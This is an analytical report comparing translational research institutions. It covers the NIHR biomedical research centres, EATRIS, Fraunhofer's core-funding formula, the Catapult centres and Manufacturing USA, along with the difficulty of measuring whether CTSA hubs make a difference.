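The regional figures are more informative, because NIHR's funding rose in some places and fell in others. Between 2019/20 and 2023/24, NIHR funding fell by 39% in London and the total funding of London's centres fell by 44%, as one would expect if NIHR funding attracts other funding. But in the region containing Oxford and Southampton, NIHR funding rose by 75% and total funding by only 12%. Four years may be too short for new grants to follow, or other funders may have made their decisions for unrelated reasons in both regions.

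### The economic return

In 2020 an earlier team from the same university estimated that extra spending on the centres returned 29% a year. Mahon and colleagues revised the calculation for the Department of Health and Social Care and got 4.7%, or 10.0% with spillovers (benefits to other companies and researchers). The estimate fell because they changed the method. They assumed health benefits would take ten years to arrive instead of four, discounted future gains and subtracted what private investors could have earned elsewhere. They found no sign that the centres were doing worse. Because the estimate depends so much on the method, neither figure should carry much weight in a funding decision.

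The researchers assumed that £100 of extra NIHR money would bring in £105 of private research spending, and that the whole £205 would yield health gains worth 13% a year from the tenth year to the twentieth. They took both assumptions from wider studies, so neither measures what the centres achieved. The £105 comes from a statistical association across British biomedical research, in which a 1% rise in government spending was associated with a 0.68% rise in private spending. The researchers acknowledge severe limitations in that analysis, including results that changed with how the model was set up.

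In their published table of yearly benefits, more than half of the health gains come from the £105 of private spending, so most of the return disappears without it. The last row below excludes the private spending and everything that follows from it.

| Benefits counted | Value today per £100 from NIHR | After subtracting the £100 |
|---|---|---|
| Health gains and company profits | £248 | £148 |
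| The same, plus spillovers | £678 | £578 |
| Health gains from NIHR's £100 alone | £115 | £15 |

The summary of the analysis gives the yield on £1 as £2.47 without spillovers and £5.78 with them, but only the first figure includes the original pound. Including it in the second would raise that figure to £6.78.

### Ten projects and several comparisons

The *Productivity Assessment* looks at individual projects. NIHR searched its records for terms such as "time saved" and found five candidates, and the centres suggested another 20. Mahon and colleagues chose ten of the 25, four of which had changed practice or policy, or had shown that a treatment was not worth adopting:

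- The PROFILE trial tested whether people newly diagnosed with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, should get powerful drugs at once instead of waiting for the disease to flare up. Flares were 55 percentage points less common in the group treated early, and urgent bowel surgery was a tenth as common. The approach saves the NHS between £1,600 and £10,000 per patient over five years and is now in British guidelines.
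- RETAKE tested a service to help people return to work after a stroke. More than 500 people at 20 hospitals took part. It improved their quality of life but did not get more of them back to work.
- OSAIRIS, software developed with Microsoft Research, helps cancer doctors plan radiotherapy. The Cambridge centre estimates that it has freed £200,000 worth of consultants' time at each of the three trusts that use it.
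- Cambridge researchers found that the share of women of reproductive age with too little folate to protect against certain birth defects had risen from 69% to 89% in a decade. The government then required millers to add folic acid to flour.

Together, these four could save between £600 million and £1 billion over ten years, compared with the £2.5 billion that NIHR has given the centres and smaller units since 2007. That estimate includes £30 million a year not spent on the stroke service, which assumes that the NHS would otherwise have introduced it nationwide without a trial. The other six cases depend on results that may never be achieved. The benefit in one of them is calculated by multiplying an assumed 1% improvement in early cancer diagnosis by average earnings. Mahon and colleagues warn against extrapolating to the whole program from projects picked for their promise.

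The examples are still useful to a founder because they show that a hospital centre can change what doctors do and that a trial with a disappointing result can save money. They also have the same problem of shared credit as NCATS's drug approvals, since the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, helped pay for PROFILE.

In an earlier study by the research institute RAND Europe, *Changing the translational research landscape*, Marjanovic, Soper and colleagues (2009) reviewed the Biomedical Research Units, smaller versions of the centres that each covered one disease area. They found that a number of hosts were using their own money to try to copy the model in other disease areas. Those hosts presumably thought the model was useful, although the units were then only about two years old. RAND Europe and the Office of Health Economics later examined the Oxford centre's effects on health, the economy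 and science, including indirect effects on the hospital's research culture, in *'Macro' Evaluation of the NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre* (Lichten, Pollitt and colleagues, 2017). The report discloses that Oxford commissioned the work.

Other researchers have compared hospitals that do a lot of research with hospitals that do little. *Research Activity and the Association with Mortality* (Ozdemir, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2015) examined adult emergency admissions in England from 2005 to 2010 and found that hospital trusts with low death rates, adjusted for patients' risks, received more research funding. *High hospital research participation and improved colorectal cancer survival outcomes* reports a similar pattern for bowel cancer, but also raises the possibility that research is only a marker of a good hospital. A well-run hospital with strong staff would attract more research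 and lose fewer patients even if the research had no effect on care.

Neither study compares hospitals that have a Biomedical Research Centre with hospitals that don't. NIHR could make a fairer comparison by using its own records to follow the applicants that narrowly won and narrowly lost each competition.

### EATRIS: one office, many laboratories

EATRIS, the European Infrastructure for Translational Medicine, has been a European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC) since 2013. The European Union created this legal form in 2009 so that countries could run research facilities together without negotiating a new treaty for each one. An ERIC's members, mainly states, govern it through their representatives. It can employ people and sign contracts in every EU country, and it is exempt from value-added tax on much of what it buys.

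EATRIS has its head office in Amsterdam. More than a hundred institutes in over a dozen countries take part, and each keeps its own staff, equipment and budget. They offer skills that few hospitals have in full, such as making cell therapies to clinical standards, developing tracers for scans and checking whether a biomarker is reliable.

Suppose a small company has an antibody against a tumour and wants to see on a scan whether the antibody reaches its target in patients. It needs a laboratory that can attach a radioactive label and a hospital nearby that can scan people within hours, before the label decays. The company describes the problem to EATRIS's Amsterdam office, which looks for member institutes with the right skills and free capacity and introduces them. The company then agrees a plan and a price with one institute and signs a contract. Without the office, it might have spent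 months writing to universities, or hired the only group it had heard of.

The user normally pays for the work, from its own funds or from a research grant. EU programs sometimes pay for selected projects. Member countries pay annual fees towards the central office, which also earns money from European research projects. The laboratories depend on their own institutes and national governments for funding.

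EATRIS therefore has no equivalent of the CTSA program's $629.6 million a year, to which NCATS can attach conditions. The office in Amsterdam can recommend an institute but can't make it accept a project. If the institute's own researchers have fully booked a scanner, outside users have to wait. Low central spending makes such a network cheap to start and easy for governments to join, but the network then depends on the institutes' goodwill and spare capacity.

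The number of member institutes is a poor measure of such a network's success, because an institute can join without ever receiving a visitor. Funders should count the enquiries that led to a contract and the users who came back for a second project. They should also ask users whether they already knew of the laboratory that did the work, because if most did, the network did little to help them find it.

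### Hospital or shared facility?

A hospital is the better place for a project that depends on patients and on the doctors who would use the result. The Crohn's disease trial needed doctors to change the order in which they used existing drugs, and it required no rare equipment. Many of the people who had to be convinced worked in the same kind of clinic as those who ran the trial. Hospital researchers will also learn early if a treatment is impractical on a busy ward.

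Hospital centres spread their benefits unevenly. Between 2019 and 2024, 74% of NIHR's funding for the centres and units went to London and to the two regions that contain Oxford, Southampton and Cambridge, where 44% of England's people live. By 2023/24 the share had fallen to 62%. Strong universities attract the best applicants, so a competition based on research quality will tend to favour the same places, and patients elsewhere may wait longer for new treatments. A founder who wants wider coverage has to fund it deliberately, for example by requiring centres to share their budgets with research institutions elsewhere. Oxford now plans to share its budget in this way.

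A shared facility makes sense when the equipment is expensive and each user needs it only occasionally. Suppose a unit that makes cell therapies for early trials costs £2 million a year to keep open, plus £50,000 for each batch. The average cost per batch is £150,000 if the unit makes 20 a year, but £450,000 if it makes five. If a commercial contractor charges £250,000 per batch, the unit has to make at least ten a year to match that price. A hospital that needs three a year would spend less by buying them from the contractor, but ten such hospitals could save a good deal of money by sharing a unit.

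The founder can avoid the fixed cost by brokering access to existing units, as EATRIS does. This works only if those units have spare capacity. If every suitable laboratory in the region has a waiting list, someone has to pay for more.

The two designs carry different risks. In a hospital, ordinary care can absorb the research money, as Cooksey described. A research nurse might cover shifts on a short-staffed ward so often that, after a year, the research award is paying for a ward nurse. This can happen without any manager deciding to divert the money. The accounts will still show that the trust spent it on research staff, so auditors need to check how those people spent their time and how many patients they recruited.

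The British data are not good enough for such a check. NIHR's annual funding for the centres and units rose by 16% between 2019/20 and 2023/24, while their staff fell from the equivalent of 2,419 full-time posts to 1,825. This could mean that money was being spent on other activities, but the staff figures look unreliable. They imply an average cost per full-time post of £17,000 in the East Midlands in 2019/20 and £130,000 in the West Midlands in 2023/24. Centres may have counted staff funded from elsewhere, or used different definitions. A founder should define which staff to count before making the first award, and require every centre to use that definition in its reports.

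A shared facility is in trouble when few people use it, or when nearly all its users work for the institute that houses it. Use may be low because outsiders don't know the facility exists, its prices are too high, or its owners put their own projects first. Recording why each unsuccessful enquiry came to nothing would show which of these is the cause. The founder could also reserve a share of the facility's time for outside users and, if demand stays low after three or four years, close it and give researchers the money to buy the service elsewhere.

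## Doing applied research for industry: Fraunhofer, Catapult and Manufacturing USA

Germany's Fraunhofer society, Britain's Catapult centres and the Manufacturing USA institutes serve companies, whereas hospital centres and shared medical facilities mostly serve researchers. A company that pays for research has a reason to ask whether it was worth the price, so these bodies find out sooner than most medical ones whether their work is useful. But few companies will pay for research they can't use for another five years, so all three networks combine companies' money with public money. The terms of that funding affect which projects they take on.

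### Fraunhofer today

Fraunhofer dates from 1949. According to its annual report, *Innovations for People and Markets*, it had 30,898 employees at the end of 2025 and spent €3.57 billion that year. It had 75 institutes then and now lists 74. Each institute specialises in a technology, such as lasers or ceramics, and sells its expertise to any industry that needs it.

Fraunhofer spends most of its money, €3.15 billion in 2025, on what it calls contract research. Companies paid €966 million of that, less than a third. Fraunhofer won another €1,254 million for projects from government ministries, the European Union, foundations and others. Core funding, 90% of it from the federal government and 10% from the German states, covered most of the remaining €932 million.

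An executive board of five runs the society. A senate of up to 26 people from research, industry and government appoints the board and approves its business plan. New statutes strengthened the senate's supervisory role in January 2025, while the senate was still dealing with an internal investigation into the conduct of former board members. The institutes choose their own research and keep separate accounts, but they are not separate legal entities. Each director is normally also a professor at a nearby university, which gives the institute students to train and recruit.

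### Why contracts don't cover the cost

Klingner and Behlau explained Fraunhofer's finances in *Bridging the Gap Between Science and Industry* in 2012, when both worked at its headquarters. An institute typically needs three to five years to develop a new technology before it has anything to sell. A company recovers its development costs from the profit on each product, but Fraunhofer is a non-profit that may not sell products in volume, and it usually charges clients only what their projects cost.

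An institute might spend €3 million developing a way to weld two metals that are hard to join, then adapt the method for one manufacturer after another, charging each the €100,000 that the adaptation costs. These fees cover only the adaptation, however many clients the institute finds, so core funding pays the €3 million for the early work.

An institute could earn money faster by testing and certifying products. Klingner and Behlau warn that this would draw it away from research and into competition with private firms. They compared Fraunhofer with similar organisations in the Netherlands, Finland and Austria and concluded that such an organisation needs more than half its budget from public sources, counting both core funding and project grants. They had an interest in that conclusion, but their reasoning about early costs applies to any organisation that sells research at cost.

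### The core funding formula

Fraunhofer's headquarters receives the core funding as a lump sum and divides it among the institutes. In 2012 it distributed 65% of the money by a formula, and Fraunhofer may have changed the rates since. Each institute received:

- a fixed €0.6 million
- 12% of its operating budget
- 15% of its revenue from the EU
- a share of its revenue from industry, which was 40% when industry supplied between 25% and 55% of the budget and 10% outside that range

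Klingner and Behlau do not say whether the 40% applied to all of an institute's industry revenue or only to the part between the two limits. The second reading fits the totals better. If every institute had resembled the average one, applying the 40% to all industry revenue would have used up the entire €424 million of core funding in 2011, not 65% of it.

On the second reading, an institute with a budget of €20 million, of which €7 million comes from industry and €1 million from the EU, gets 10% of its first €5 million from industry and 40% of the other €2 million. Its formula funding, in millions of euros, is:

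0.6 + (0.12 × 20) + (0.1 × 5 + 0.4 × 2) + (0.15 × 1) = 4.45

The next table shows what happens when its income changes, in millions of euros, if its budget stays at €20 million.

| Change | Outside income | Formula funding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins another €1 million from industry | +1.00 | +0.40 | +1.40 |
| Loses €1 million from industry | −1.00 | −0.40 | −1.40 |
| Replaces €1 million from industry with a German government grant | 0 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
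| Replaces €1 million from industry with an EU grant | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

An institute that loses a contract therefore also loses core funding. It has to repay any deficit out of the next year's core funding, and if it can't balance its budget, it has to shrink.

The formula also affects which projects a director prefers. A €1 million contract from industry brings in €400,000 more core funding than a German grant of the same size, and the institute can spend that money on research it chooses. A director may therefore accept a dull contract to fund more interesting research. Above 55%, another €1 million from industry adds only €100,000 in core funding, which discourages an institute from becoming a consultancy.

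The funding formula gives the least encouragement to the institutes with the fewest clients. An institute that gets 10% of its budget from industry earns only €100,000 in core funding for each extra €1 million it brings in from clients. The formula also makes the institutes rivals, because the government fixes the total and headquarters can't raise everyone's funding in a year when they all win more contracts.

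Fraunhofer used the other 35% of its core funding partly to offset these effects. It spent 15% on internal competitions for risky research and for projects that several institutes run together, and 10% on equipment. The board kept the last 10% for purposes such as rescuing institutes in financial trouble and helping new directors start projects.

An institute's funding in a given year can still differ from the result of this arithmetic. *The Institute in figures* reports that internal funding at Fraunhofer IAP, a polymer research institute, fell by 10.9% in 2024 although income from industry rose by 2.7%. Income from public projects rose by 28.3% that year, so the institute may have needed less core money. Institutes can carry unspent core funding forward.

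### A record year and a shrinking reserve

Fraunhofer aims for an even balance between income from industry and from public projects. Fraunhofer's *Finances* reports that industry supplied 31.0% of the 2025 budget, and German federal and state projects supplied 30.1%. But the EU and other sources supplied another 10%, mostly from public bodies, foundations and universities.

Industry's share also includes €198 million in licence fees. Fraunhofer's most successful patent pools, in which several owners license their patents together, cover audio and video coding. The fees come from old inventions, so they are a poor measure of demand for the institutes' current work. Research contracts with companies came to €768 million, about 24% of spending on contract research.

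Total revenue from industry was still a record, 11% higher than in 2024. Even so, Fraunhofer took €60 million from its reserve of licence fees to balance its budget and cover extra needs at the institutes. That and other withdrawals helped reduce the reserve from €328 million to €231 million in a year. The number of employees fell by 979.

In response, Fraunhofer introduced an index of each institute's ability to survive under its funding model. The index covers current finances, the balance of income and, for the long term, the institute's capacity to produce new research. Headquarters can intervene in an institute that is in crisis. The index is supposed to reveal trouble earlier than the formula, which penalises an institute only after it has lost contracts.

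### Do Fraunhofer's clients grow faster?

Comin, Licht and colleagues (2019), in *Do Companies Benefit from Public Research Organizations?*, tried to measure Fraunhofer's effect on its clients. They matched Fraunhofer's confidential project records with the German part of the Community Innovation Survey, which follows the same companies over several years. The contracts dated from 1997 to 2014, according to a VoxEU column by the same researchers.

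A simple comparison of clients with other firms would mislead, because a growing company with good engineers is more likely to hire Fraunhofer and would probably have kept growing anyway. Economists usually deal with this by finding an instrument, which is something that changes how much a firm spends at Fraunhofer but has no other effect on its growth. A lottery for research vouchers would do. Comin and colleagues had nothing like that, so they constructed an instrument from the data, using a method that the economist Arthur Lewbel published in 2012. In general, the method works like this:

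1. Predict each firm's spending from a characteristic such as its size, and record the error in the prediction.
2. Multiply that error by the difference between the firm's size and the average size.
3. Use the result as the instrument when estimating how spending affects growth.

The method requires the errors to vary more among some firms, such as large ones, than among others, and researchers can check this. It also assumes that hidden causes of both spending and growth, such as good management, link the two equally strongly in firms of every size, which researchers can't observe directly. If good management raises both spending and growth more in large firms than in small ones, the estimated effect of Fraunhofer will include some of the effect of good management.

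Comin and colleagues found that a 1% increase in the size of a firm's Fraunhofer contracts raised its sales growth by 1.3 percentage points and its productivity growth by 0.8 points. They estimated gains of 18% in sales and 12% in productivity over 15 years. Firms gained more if they worked with Fraunhofer more often, or if they used it to create new technology rather than only to get help with existing technology. Working with Fraunhofer more often could also be a result of larger gains, since a firm that gained from one project is more likely to come back for a second.

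The short-run effects are too large to take literally. The VoxEU column, which describes an earlier version of the study, reports that a 1% increase in spending on Fraunhofer contracts raises sales growth by 1.4 percentage points. A firm with sales of €10 million and Fraunhofer contracts of €100,000 would therefore gain €140,000 in sales by spending another €1,000. But the column also estimates that each euro spent at Fraunhofer adds about €13 in sales, which would make the gain €13,000. The two estimates agree only for a firm that spends about a tenth of its sales on Fraunhofer contracts, and few firms can spend that much.

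Estimates for the whole economy vary even more. The researchers used the €13 figure to calculate that Fraunhofer's industry projects added €2.2 billion a year to the German economy, slightly more than Fraunhofer's entire budget at the time. Their calculation leaves out benefits from its public projects, but also sales that clients took from German competitors. The 2019 version estimates that doubling industry's spending at Fraunhofer, by €0.68 billion, would raise German productivity by 0.55%, which is worth at least €16 billion a year in an economy of more than €3 trillion. Grant, Figus and Schubert later attributed 1.6% of German GDP and 437,000 jobs to all of Fraunhofer's activities.

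Torben Schubert, who co-wrote both studies, worked at a Fraunhofer institute and a Swedish university, according to the affiliations that Comin and colleagues listed in 2018. His Fraunhofer job probably helped the team get the confidential records, but it is also a reason to want an outside replication. Fraunhofer warns against treating the macroeconomic results of another of its impact studies as precise estimates.

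Research on other countries makes some positive effect more believable. *The Effect of Technology Transfers from Public Research Institutes and Universities* (García-Vega and Vicente-Chirivella, 2020) followed more than 10,000 Spanish firms from 2005 to 2014. It matched firms that bought research from public institutes or universities with similar firms that didn't, and compared how the two groups changed. Buying from either source made firms more innovative. Together, the studies make it likely that Fraunhofer helps its clients, but they don't provide a rate of return that a founder could use in a budget.

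### Britain copies the model

In 2010 Hermann Hauser, a venture capitalist and co-founder of the computer company Acorn, reviewed how Britain could get more commercial value from its research. He looked at Fraunhofer and similar bodies abroad and recommended that the government build a network of technology centres with long-term public support. Once established, each centre was to get about a third of its income from a core grant, a third from competitive research grants and a third from business. The government accepted the plan, and the first Catapult centre opened in 2011.

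Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, established and works with the nine centres now in the Catapult network, according to Innovation Launchpad's *Researcher in Residence Showcase ’26* (2026). The centres work in fields such as manufacturing, energy, satellites, and cell and gene therapy, and each is a non-profit company with its own board. The government promised the network about £1.6 billion for the five years from 2023.

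Britain copied the proportions of Fraunhofer's income more closely than the process that had produced them. German institutes had spent decades building up clients, and could use the funding formula to work out how much core funding the next contract would bring. A new Catapult had a building and equipment but few customers, and Innovate UK negotiated the centre's core grant for several years at a time. The split of income into thirds was a target, and earning more from business did not automatically increase the grant.

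The accounting firm EY reviewed the network for the government in 2017 and found that performance varied widely between centres, that objectives and governance were often unclear, and that many centres could not show what difference they had made. Several also depended on public money more than Hauser's model allowed. Innovate UK responded with closer supervision and new delivery plans. The centres for cities and for transport merged in April 2019 to form the Connected Places Catapult.

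The UK government (2021) then carried out its own review of the network, covering how the centres helped companies commercialise research, how well they worked with partners, whether performance management encouraged the right things, and how to improve evaluation. It did not question the network's original purpose, and it left the assessment of individual centres to Innovate UK's quarterly monitoring. EY had found large differences between centres, so ministers could not tell from a review of the whole network which ones deserved more money and which should close.

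Some centres have since published their own evaluations. Connected Places Catapult's *8,468 jobs and £698m investment linked to innovation support* reports that businesses it supported have contributed to 8,468 jobs. Those that received intensive support have raised at least £698 million from private investors since April 2019. The cumulative total doesn't show that investment fell to £42 million in 2025/26, from an average of about £109 million a year over the previous six years. Investors may have had less money for young companies in general, or the centre may have been supporting different firms.

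Investment totals also include money that the firms would have raised without help. The Energy Systems Catapult has used a better method, which compares changes in supported firms with changes in similar unsupported firms over the same period. Its *Unlocking innovation* concludes that the centre helps promising green companies, particularly in securing funding, and announces another round of the analysis. The comparison can still mislead if the centre picks firms that were about to raise money anyway, but it is the right kind of evidence to ask of all nine centres.

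### Manufacturing USA and the planned end of federal support

The United States also modeled its Manufacturing USA institutes on Fraunhofer, but originally planned to fund them for only a few years. Each institute is a partnership of companies, universities and others that works on one field of manufacturing, such as robotics or biological drugs. The Department of Commerce, Defense or Energy sponsors it, and an office in the Commerce Department coordinates the network. By 2019 the three departments had provided $1 billion, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. That averaged about $70 million for each of the 14 institutes then in the network. By 2023 there were 17.

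Manufacturing USA institutes have to match their federal money at least dollar for dollar from other sources, such as companies, universities and state governments. Partners can often contribute equipment or staff time instead of cash. The match shows that someone else wants the work, though a company gives up less by lending an idle machine than by contributing the same amount in cash.

Federal support was meant to last five to seven years, on the assumption that by then companies would value an institute enough to pay for it themselves. The program's governing law, as reproduced by FindLaw, still includes among its purposes a "stable and sustainable business model without the need for long-term Federal funding".

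The matching rule makes that unlikely. Suppose an institute spends $20 million a year, half of it federal. A member that contributes $1 million helps direct research worth $2 million. Once the federal money ends, the same $1 million buys only $1 million of research, and the member has to share the results with competitors. Some members will reduce their contributions or leave, so the institute may lose well over half its budget.

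An institute can avoid this by doing work that benefits one company at a time, because companies will pay full price for it. But it then stops working on the shared problems that justified public money. In its 2019 report, GAO found that institutes were planning for the end of their initial funding, which they expected to affect their operations.

That December, Congress removed a requirement that agencies consider whether a proposed institute could function without long-term federal funding, and it let the Commerce and Energy departments renew awards after a merit review. But the law kept the goal of independence from federal funding, so institute managers had to plan for that support to end even though they hoped it would continue.

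GAO reported in 2025 that the institutes generally increased their total funding, membership and research between fiscal years 2019 and 2023, while relying less on basic awards from their sponsoring departments. Membership fees and other non-federal sources made up part of the difference, and other federal awards for particular projects made up the rest. An institute that replaces a basic award with federal project money depends less on its sponsor but still depends on the government. It may also have less freedom, since a project award usually pays only for the project.

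The sponsors can also slow the institutes down. In 2025, GAO recommended that the Energy Department track how long it takes to review institutes' requests to fund projects and admit members. The department agreed to do this and to look for ways to shorten the process, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open. A company that has to wait months for federal approval to join an institute may go elsewhere.

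The original plan would have ended federal support for the oldest institutes years ago, but the National Academies (2026), which advise the government on science, now want it to spend more. In a report presented in May, they credited the institutes with useful technology programs, innovative training and support for young manufacturing industries. But they found that too little money had limited the program's effect on American manufacturing as a whole. They urged the program to "Go Bigger", with new funding and a new system of governance across federal agencies.

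It is hard to say whether the Manufacturing USA institutes have earned a larger budget. In 2019, GAO reported that the program had long-term goals but no measurable near-term ones. In 2022, it found that the Commerce Department had still not fully carried out GAO's recommendations on performance goals for the network. A larger budget should come with measurable near-term goals, or the institutes will be just as hard to judge at the next review.

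### Setting the terms

A new body needs a larger share of core funding than an established one, because it has to develop something to sell before it has clients. A founder could set core funding at 80% of the budget and reduce it to about a third over seven or eight years, on a schedule published in advance. After that, a formula like Fraunhofer's can reward contracts, but it would work better with a constant rate from the first euro of contract income up to a ceiling, so that an institute with few clients has as much reason to find another as an institute with many.

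Whoever controls an institute's flexible funding largely sets its research agenda. Fraunhofer's institutes decide how to spend their core funding, and clients influence those decisions through the research they are willing to buy. This keeps research responsive to the market, but different institutes can develop the same expertise. At Manufacturing USA, members have a say in an institute's priorities, and the sponsoring department reviews its projects. Group decisions suit shared needs such as a common testing standard, but companies may be reluctant to reveal the problems that matter most to them.

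The contract has to specify who may use the results. Fraunhofer insists on keeping the right to use what it learns in other applications, as long as this doesn't harm the client. For example, a carmaker might get exclusive use of a new coating on engine parts, while the institute remains free to adapt it for surgical instruments. If the carmaker owned everything, the institute could not offer the method to anyone else, and the core funding behind it would have subsidised one company. In an institute whose members share the results, no firm gains an advantage over the others, so this arrangement works best for problems they all want solved.

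Small firms need separate arrangements because fixed costs weigh more heavily on them. For its 2022 report, GAO surveyed only institute members and found that manufacturers with fewer than 500 employees were generally satisfied and engaged with their institutes. The survey did not count firms that had decided not to join. Officials said membership fees could keep small firms away, and described efforts to offset them. In a Fraunhofer survey, more than 80% of 215 small and medium-sized clients said they would work with it again, but this too left out firms that had never become clients. A founder could offer short, subsidised first projects and count how many of those firms later return at full price.

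Researchers also bring knowledge to companies when they leave Fraunhofer for jobs in industry. Klingner and Behlau report that several hundred scientists a year made this move, and they consider hiring a trained researcher a more effective way to transfer knowledge than receiving a report. Fraunhofer encourages these moves by initially hiring most researchers for terms of three to five years. An institution that measured only its research contracts would count these departures as a loss.

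An end date makes sense for a project or a body with one task it can finish, but less so for a body that works on problems no single company will pay to solve, because those problems will still lack a sponsor in seven years. A review with real consequences suits such a body better. For instance, every five years the funder could renew, shrink or close each institute according to targets it set at the start.

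### Signs of drift

A body that sells research can drift into consultancy without losing income. Testing an existing product is quick and reliable work, and the revenue counts towards the industry target just as revenue from new research does. Klingner and Behlau acknowledge that Fraunhofer has to show that its money comes from high-level research. A useful measure is the share of contract income from methods the institute has developed or substantially improved in the past five years. If that share falls while total contract income rises, the institute is relying more on its old knowledge. Counting patents is a poor substitute, since staff with a patent target can file patents that nobody needs.

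An institute that has trouble finding clients may turn to public grants. If a centre with £10 million from each of its three sources loses half its industry income and wins £5 million more in public grants, its budget stays at £30 million, but its ratio of public project income to industry income rises from 1 to 3. Fraunhofer's ratio rose from 1.40 in 2021 to 1.59 in 2023, then fell to 1.30 in 2025. Most of the latest improvement came from higher industry income, but part of it came from a fall in public project income, so a funder should look at both amounts as well as the ratio.

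Dependence on a few large firms is more dangerous under a formula that rewards contracts. If the €20 million institute in the earlier example gets €3 million of its €7 million in industry revenue from one manufacturer and that client leaves, industry's share of its budget falls to 20%. Its formula funding drops by €0.9 million, so it loses a total of €3.9 million, almost a fifth of its budget. Long before the client leaves, the institute may have shaped its research around what the manufacturer wants. Fraunhofer's industry revenue comes from a variety of sectors, with only 4.6% from makers of motor vehicles, but that is an average over 75 institutes, and one of them could still rely on a single carmaker. Each institute should therefore report the share of its industry revenue that comes from its largest client and from its five largest.

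## Measuring whether a translational institution makes a difference

A Fraunhofer institute gets some evidence of its value each time a client decides whether to come back. A CTSA hub depends mainly on one federal program, and the NCATS scientists who prepare drugs for rare diseases may never have a paying customer, so their funders need another way to find out what the money changes. An evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without the institution, known as the counterfactual, and compare it with what did happen. She should plan how to do this before the first awards, because some of the best comparisons are impossible to set up later.

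### State what should change

The NIH launched the CTSA program to make clinical and translational research faster and more efficient. An evaluator can't test whether it has until someone says which research should speed up, between which two points, and by how much. A hub could promise, for example, to cut the median time from a trial's ethics approval to its first patient from 120 days to 80 within four years, without raising the share of trials that fail to recruit. Without the recruitment condition, the hub could meet the target by opening trials that aren't ready.

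The hub should also write down how it expects to cause the change. Suppose it pays for a statistician so that trials will enrol enough patients to give a clear answer. If trials are still too small after five years, the evaluator can check whether investigators never consulted the statistician, came to her too late or ignored her advice. If the hub hasn't written down the steps it expected, the funder will have a reason to cut the budget after a poor result but won't know what to fix.

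In an early evaluation report, NIH (2008) used "process evaluation" to mean checking whether a program operates as planned and reaches the people it should serve. Such checks are useful in the first years. But Trochim, Rubio and Thomas (2013) wrote in *Evaluation Guidelines for the Clinical and Translational Science Awards (CTSAs)* that evaluation should also show the program to be "demonstrably effective", which is much harder to do.

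### Choose measures and keep them

The result of a comparison can depend on the measure used. *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants* (Zheng and Hutchins, 2026) compared research by the NIH's own scientists with research the agency funds at universities. University grants produced more papers and citations per dollar, while in-house research did better on clinical impact. A funder that wanted new treatments would therefore misallocate its money if it judged research by the number of papers.

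The CTSA program has changed its approach to measurement several times. *Opportunities for strengthening CTSA evaluation* (Patel, Rainwater and colleagues, 2019) traces the changes through NCATS's calls for applications. Hubs once had to describe their evaluation plans in a separate, detailed part of the application. From 2012 NCATS made this part of the section on administration. In 2014 it introduced the common metrics and dissolved the committee through which the hubs' evaluators worked together.

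The metrics included the number of days an ethics review took, the share of trainees who stayed in research, and whether pilot projects led to publications and further grants. Another metric compared a trial's recruitment with its schedule, so a trial that had enrolled 30% of its patients halfway through the recruitment period scored 0.6. A hub can use such figures to see where its applications or trials are delayed. They are less useful for judging the program, and Patel and colleagues, who worked at hubs themselves, doubted that the metrics could show its impact. A hub can also report shorter ethics reviews without speeding them up, by counting days only from when an application is complete.

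*Using the payback framework to evaluate the outcomes of pilot projects* (Rollins, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2020) reports that by 2020 NCATS no longer required the metrics on pilot projects. An evaluator needs the same measure every year to see a trend over fifteen years, so a funder should choose a few plain measures and not change them, even to improve them.

In 2022 the program began another search for measures. Kane, Trochim and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the road ahead*, asked hub administrators, hub evaluators and NCATS staff for suggestions and condensed 320 responses into 81 measures. Participants sorted these into groups, and software drew a map on which measures that many people had grouped together appeared close to each other. Finally, 101 people rated each measure from 1 to 5 for importance and for how feasible it would be to collect. The table shows some of the average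 ratings.

| Measure | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Participation of underrepresented groups in trials | 4.14 | 3.34 |
| Clinical and medical benefits | 3.71 | 2.66 |
| Economic benefits | 3.43 | 2.35 |
| Pilot projects that led to outside funding | 3.32 | 3.73 |
| Return on investment | 3.20 | 2.24 |
| FDA approvals | 3.16 | 3.78 |
| New care options for trial participants, relative to other local providers | 2.87 | 1.96 |
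| Views of the hub's web pages | 2.04 | 4.51 |

Participants rated page views the most feasible of the 81 measures and the least important. Return on investment scored slightly below average for importance and second to last for feasibility. Their doubts were reasonable, because a hub cannot calculate its return without knowing what would have happened anyway. But nearly all the participants worked at hubs or NCATS, which could look bad on such a measure, and only one was a community partner. Administrators ranked long-term effects in the bottom third for importance, whereas evaluators and NCATS staff put them in the top third. Only one measure explicitly compared hubs with other organisations, and it received the lowest feasibility rating.

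Four of the measures came from the Translational Science Benefits Model, which researchers at Washington University in St. Louis published in 2017, according to Washington University ICTS, the university's hub. The model lists clinical, community, economic and policy benefits that a project might produce, such as a new treatment guideline, a health program, a product on sale or a change in the law. *Measuring the impact of science*, from CLIC, the CTSA program's coordinating centre, presents the model as a way for scientists to demonstrate the effects of their work. Hubs have adopted the model, and a collection of their evaluations, *Impact evaluation using the Translational Science Benefits Model framework*, appeared in November 2025.

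The model is a good checklist because it helps evaluators look for results beyond publications. On its own, it covers only the projects that a hub supported. If 40 of those projects changed a guideline, evaluators still need to know how many would have done so without the hub. They could start by applying the same checklist to projects that the hub turned down.

Evaluation also helps a program survive. Molldrem, Moses and colleagues argue in *Metrics Producing Science* that CTSA metrics shaped the field of translational science and helped persuade policymakers that it deserved public money. They disclose that the paper will count towards their hub's targets. A funder should therefore expect hubs to prefer measures that make the program look worthwhile, even when everyone reports honestly.

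### Why hubs are hard to compare

The NIH gave hubs to the medical schools that already did the most clinical research, and nearly all schools of that kind now have one. The schools left for comparison mostly have fewer researchers and less money. The most valuable effects, on patients' health, can also take more than a decade to appear, and by then much else has changed.

*Academic influencers* examined 30,217 papers by people on CTSA training grants and found that they received, on average, about twice as many citations as comparable NIH-funded papers. But CTSA hubs select these people competitively, so many would have written influential papers without the training. The citation scores also varied enormously, which suggests that a few very highly cited papers raised the average.

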